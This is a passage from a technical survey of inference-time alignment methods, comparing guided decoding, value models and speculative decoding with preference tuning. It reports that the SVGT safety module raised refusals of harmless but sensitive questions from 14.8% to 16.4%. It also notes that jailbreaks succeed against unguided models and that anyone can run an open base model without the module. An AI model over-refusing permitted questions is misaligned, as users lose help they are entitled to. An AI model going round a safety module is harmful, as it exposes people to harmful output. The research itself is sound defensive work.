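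A system with a gate could skip calls more simply. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for value and knowledge, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. The value and knowledge models can together shift the difference between two candidates' weighted scores by at most 0.2. If one candidate leads on safety by more than 0.25, it wins whatever those two models output, so the system doesn't need to run them.

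### Letting a small model write first

The other way to reduce computation is to generate the candidates more efficiently. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. The checking rule preserves the large model's output distribution, so it rejects many good tokens that the large model would have been unlikely to write.

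Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, replace that rule with a score:

1. The small model writes the next reasoning step.
2. A process reward model scores it from 0 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0.7, the system keeps the step. Otherwise, the large model writes the step instead.

With a 7-billion-parameter drafter and scorer and a 72-billion-parameter large model, this method solved 88.0% of MATH500 problems. The large model alone solved 85.6% and used nearly 4.4 times as much computation. The average over six benchmarks rose less, from 71.8% to 72.7%.

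The 4.4-fold saving is probably too high. Liao and colleagues compare the scorer's 18 calls per question to generating 18 tokens, but the scorer has to read every token of every step. If their total counts calls this way, including the reading would lower the saving to about 3. The large model must also read the small model's steps before it can take over, which reduces the saving further.

The method did worse on general chat, where it used an ordinary reward model for lack of a process reward model. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 18.9%, compared with 24.5% for the large model alone. The reward model had 8 billion parameters, as many as the large model, so scoring every step took about as much computation as generating the whole response with the large model.

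Guided Speculative Inference, the method of Geuter and colleagues, has the small model write several candidate steps and corrects their scores for the fact that the wrong model wrote them:

adjusted score = r + (1/λ) · log(p_large / p_small)

Here r is the process reward model's score, and p_large and p_small are the probabilities that the two models give to the step. The strength λ was 20 in the experiments, so if the large model gives a step 1/100 of the probability that the small model gives it, the step's score falls by 0.23. The system picks one candidate by soft best-of-N, using the adjusted scores. If the chosen candidate's adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes a new set of candidates.

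Without the correction, the system would approximate the small model's tilted distribution instead of the large model's. Geuter and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, the distribution of corrected samples gets as close as desired to the large model's tilted distribution. But at λ = 20 and with rewards up to 1, their formula requires more than 10^17 candidates to guarantee a KL divergence below 1. They used at most 256, so their experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

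In those experiments, the method was more accurate than Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding and nearly as accurate as drawing every candidate from the large model. With four candidates, a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter and a 14-billion-parameter large model, a response took about 15 seconds, compared with 21 when the large model wrote every candidate and 9 when the small model did. The 7-billion-parameter scorer took up a significant share of the time. The correction also sometimes led the system to reject a correct step because the large model would have worded it differently.

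*Arbitrage* (2025) objects to fixed thresholds because a low score doesn't mean the large model would do better. On a very hard step, both models may fail, which wastes the call to the large model. The paper proposes calling the large model only when it is likely to write a better step. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) drops the external scorer and judges each step by signals from inside the models.

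### Guided models against tuned models

GenARM was the first guidance method that performed about as well as preference tuning. It multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a scorer, which is also a language model. Training raises the scorer's total log-probability for the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. One pass through each model scores every possible next token, so the system doesn't have to score candidates one at a time.

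Xu and colleagues trained the scorer and a DPO model with the same training budget, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama and going once through the same preference data. GPT-4 then compared responses to 300 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The Transfer-Q method generates 20 tokens ahead for each of ten possible next tokens and scores the results.

| Guided method | Score against DPO | Seconds for 128 tokens |
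|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |

With 300 prompts, 51.4% is too close to 50% to show that either method is better. GenARM also used more computation, because it runs two 7-billion-parameter models for every token while the DPO model runs alone. With the same computation, the DPO model could have generated two responses and kept the better one.

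Guidance is more worthwhile for a larger base model, because the scorer adds proportionally less computation. Xu and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, which adds only about a tenth to the computation per token. This achieved more than 70% of the improvement gained by training the large model with DPO. It also beat best-of-16 while using much less computation during generation.

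More recent comparisons use much the same setup. Shen and colleagues tested LLMdoctor with the same 2023 Llama model and DPO settings as GenARM, and it scored 61.0% against DPO. A stronger base model or a better-tuned DPO run might eliminate that lead.

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) question the use of a single score. If people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their preferences. The paper's two methods treat guidance as a game between two models, where each model's objective is to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. On three datasets, the guided models did much better than the base model, and their performance converged to that of fine-tuned models without exceeding it.

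These results do not show that guidance can match everything a developer does after pretraining. Sparse Junction Steering came closest to testing this, and its results against official instruction-tuned models were mixed.

Whether guidance or training takes less computation also depends on the number of responses. Suppose a developer trains a 72-billion-parameter model with DPO on 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses, going through the data three times. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and DPO's frozen reference model adds 2, for a total of about 10^20 operations. In the SafeWork-R1 example that uses less computation, guidance adds about 6 × 10^14 operations per response. Training therefore takes less computation than guidance after about 170,000 responses, leaving aside collecting the pairs and training the value models. A popular chatbot would produce that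 many responses very quickly, but a hospital's internal tool might take years.

### Training with selection in mind

A developer can also combine the two. Ordinary RLHF trains a model to write one good response, but if the system will later draw four and keep the best, a model that is usually mediocre and sometimes excellent may serve better. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train the model for the selection it will undergo:

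1. For each training prompt, the base model writes 100 responses. The reward of a new response becomes its rank u, the share of those 100 that it beats.
2. A function chosen for the selection method transforms the rank. For best-of-4, they use e^(10u).
3. Standard RLHF trains the model on the transformed reward.

When the reward is e^(10u), a response at the median receives 148, one at the 90th percentile about 8,100 and one at the top about 22,000. Improving the model's very best responses therefore raises the reward most.

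The same method can prepare a model for an attacker who asks repeatedly and needs only one harmful response. The reward is then −e^(−10u), which is −1 for the worst response and nearly zero from the median upwards, so training focuses on removing the worst responses.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any selection procedure, the reward can be transformed so that ordinary RLHF produces the best model for that procedure. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for real models, so they chose simple functions that worked well in small simulations. With these functions, the win rate after best-of-4 selection was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and 8% higher on summarisation than with the best existing training methods. The win rate for the worst of several responses was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. They tested selection among complete responses, not step-by-step guidance with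 value models.

Distillation removes the extra computation during generation by training the base model to imitate its own selected responses. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) describes BoNBoN as training the model on the best of n responses and on the contrast between the best and the worst. After training, the model generates one response instead of n.

The target of this training is a tilted distribution. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N · u^(N−1). If the reward r is log u and β is 1/(N − 1), the tilt exp(r/β) is u^(N−1), which is the same factor without the constant N. Best-of-N distillation is therefore RLHF with the logarithm of the rank as its reward.

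A developer could distil SafeWork-R1's guided responses in the same way. Generating each training example would take about five times the normal compute, but the trained model would need no extra compute afterwards. However, it would also learn the value models' mistakes. Changing the balance between safety and knowledge would then require another round of training, whereas the guided system only needs new weights in the gate.

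### Should values sit in a separate module?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's values belong in its weights. A separate module has practical advantages because a developer can replace it without retraining the base model, log its scores and adjust its influence to the context.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, make a stronger claim, which is that separate values also hold more steadily. Each layer of a language model adds to a shared internal state, and they argue that the demands of the task can distort whatever that state contains about values. An adversarial prompt can exploit this. Their system, SVGT, leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a small module that works as follows:

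1. The module reads the hidden states at a middle-to-late layer and compresses them into 128 or 256 numbers. One part of the module looks for signs of harm in the text alone, and another takes the prompt into account.
2. A classifier scores the result for safety. Its gradient shows which change would make the score rise fastest.
3. The module turns that direction into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens". These are vectors, not words, and the system inserts them just after the prompt, where the base model attends to them as it would to text.
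4. Every five tokens, the module recomputes the bridge tokens and blends them with the old ones, giving the old ones a weight of 0.8.

SVGT doesn't compare candidates, so it doesn't generate text only to discard it. Its classifier evaluates the current state and doesn't predict the finished response, so it is closer to a verifier than to a value model.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

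| Base model | Unguided | Safety instruction in the prompt | DPO | SVGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3% | 41.2% | 29.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0% | 37.0% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 17.2% |

Four independent judges gave similar results on 100 of the Llama responses, with attack success rates of 63% to 67% without SVGT and 19% to 21% with it. SVGT also lowered the rate from 67% to 23% on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations it was not trained on.

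SVGT increased memory use by 3% and response time by 52% to 65%. Accuracy fell by two to three points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive questions rose from 14.8% to 16.4%.

The evidence that values are steadier in a separate module than in trained weights is weaker. On familiar data, SVGT's module separated safe from harmful text with an AUC of 0.96, and an ordinary network of similar size reached 0.91. On ToxicChat, the module fell to 0.79 and the ordinary network to 0.58, barely better than chance. The module's design evidently helps it cope with new data, but both networks were separate from the base model, so this test can't show whether separation itself helps. The comparison with DPO, which trains the base model's weights, is more relevant, but SVGT also used two extra datasets of toxic text for training. The module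 also isn't fully independent, because its only input is the base model's hidden states, so a clever prompt that distorts those states distorts the module's input too.

How the module acts on the base model also matters. When Chen and colleagues added the same correction directly to the hidden states instead of using bridge tokens, the average harm score on one dataset rose from 7.8 to 13.3 and the text became less fluent.

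The main argument against separate modules is that they leave the base model unchanged. The attacks still succeed 77% of the time against Mistral-7B on its own, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it without the module. People can undo safety training too, but that usually takes further training. A company that serves its model only through its own interface doesn't have this problem, so modules suit closed models better than open ones.

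Closed models can be hard for outsiders to guide during generation, although Hosseini and colleagues give the lack of access to model parameters as a reason to prefer guidance over fine-tuning. GenARM needs the base model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't fully provide, and HSRM and SVGT need its hidden states. Outsiders may only be able to use best-of-N on complete responses.

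### Beyond the first response

Most of these experiments score a single response, but people often talk to a chatbot for many turns. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of other kinds of steering last. It used fixed and adaptive versions of two methods, system prompts and adding a vector to the model's hidden states. The ten-turn conversations involved a choice between two respectable values, such as independence and security. A second language model played the user and pushed towards one of the values. A probe on the steered model's internal activations measured which value that model leaned towards.

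The effect of steering often faded after early success. In one set of conversations, a system prompt steered Qwen3-14B towards independence while the user pushed for security. The model's lean towards independence fell from 2.1 after the first response to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. In 39 of the 48 cases where the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the responses leaned on average towards the value that the model already favoured, whichever side was pushing for it.

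Adding a vector to the hidden states steered more consistently in the intended direction but could make the text incoherent. When steered towards security, Qwen3-14B fell into repetitive loops, and its coherence score dropped from about 83 out of 100 to 25 or less. The adaptive version reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

Liscio and colleagues didn't test value models, whose effects might last longer. A system prompt appears once, and the growing conversation can outweigh it, whereas a value model scores new candidates at every step. But it can choose only among continuations that the base model proposes, and after several turns of pressure these may all favour the user's position. Researchers could test this with the same ten-turn conversations by recording the value scores of both the chosen and the rejected candidates. Falling scores across all the candidates would mean that the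 base model had drifted, while a wide spread would mean that the value model still had meaningfully different candidates to choose from.
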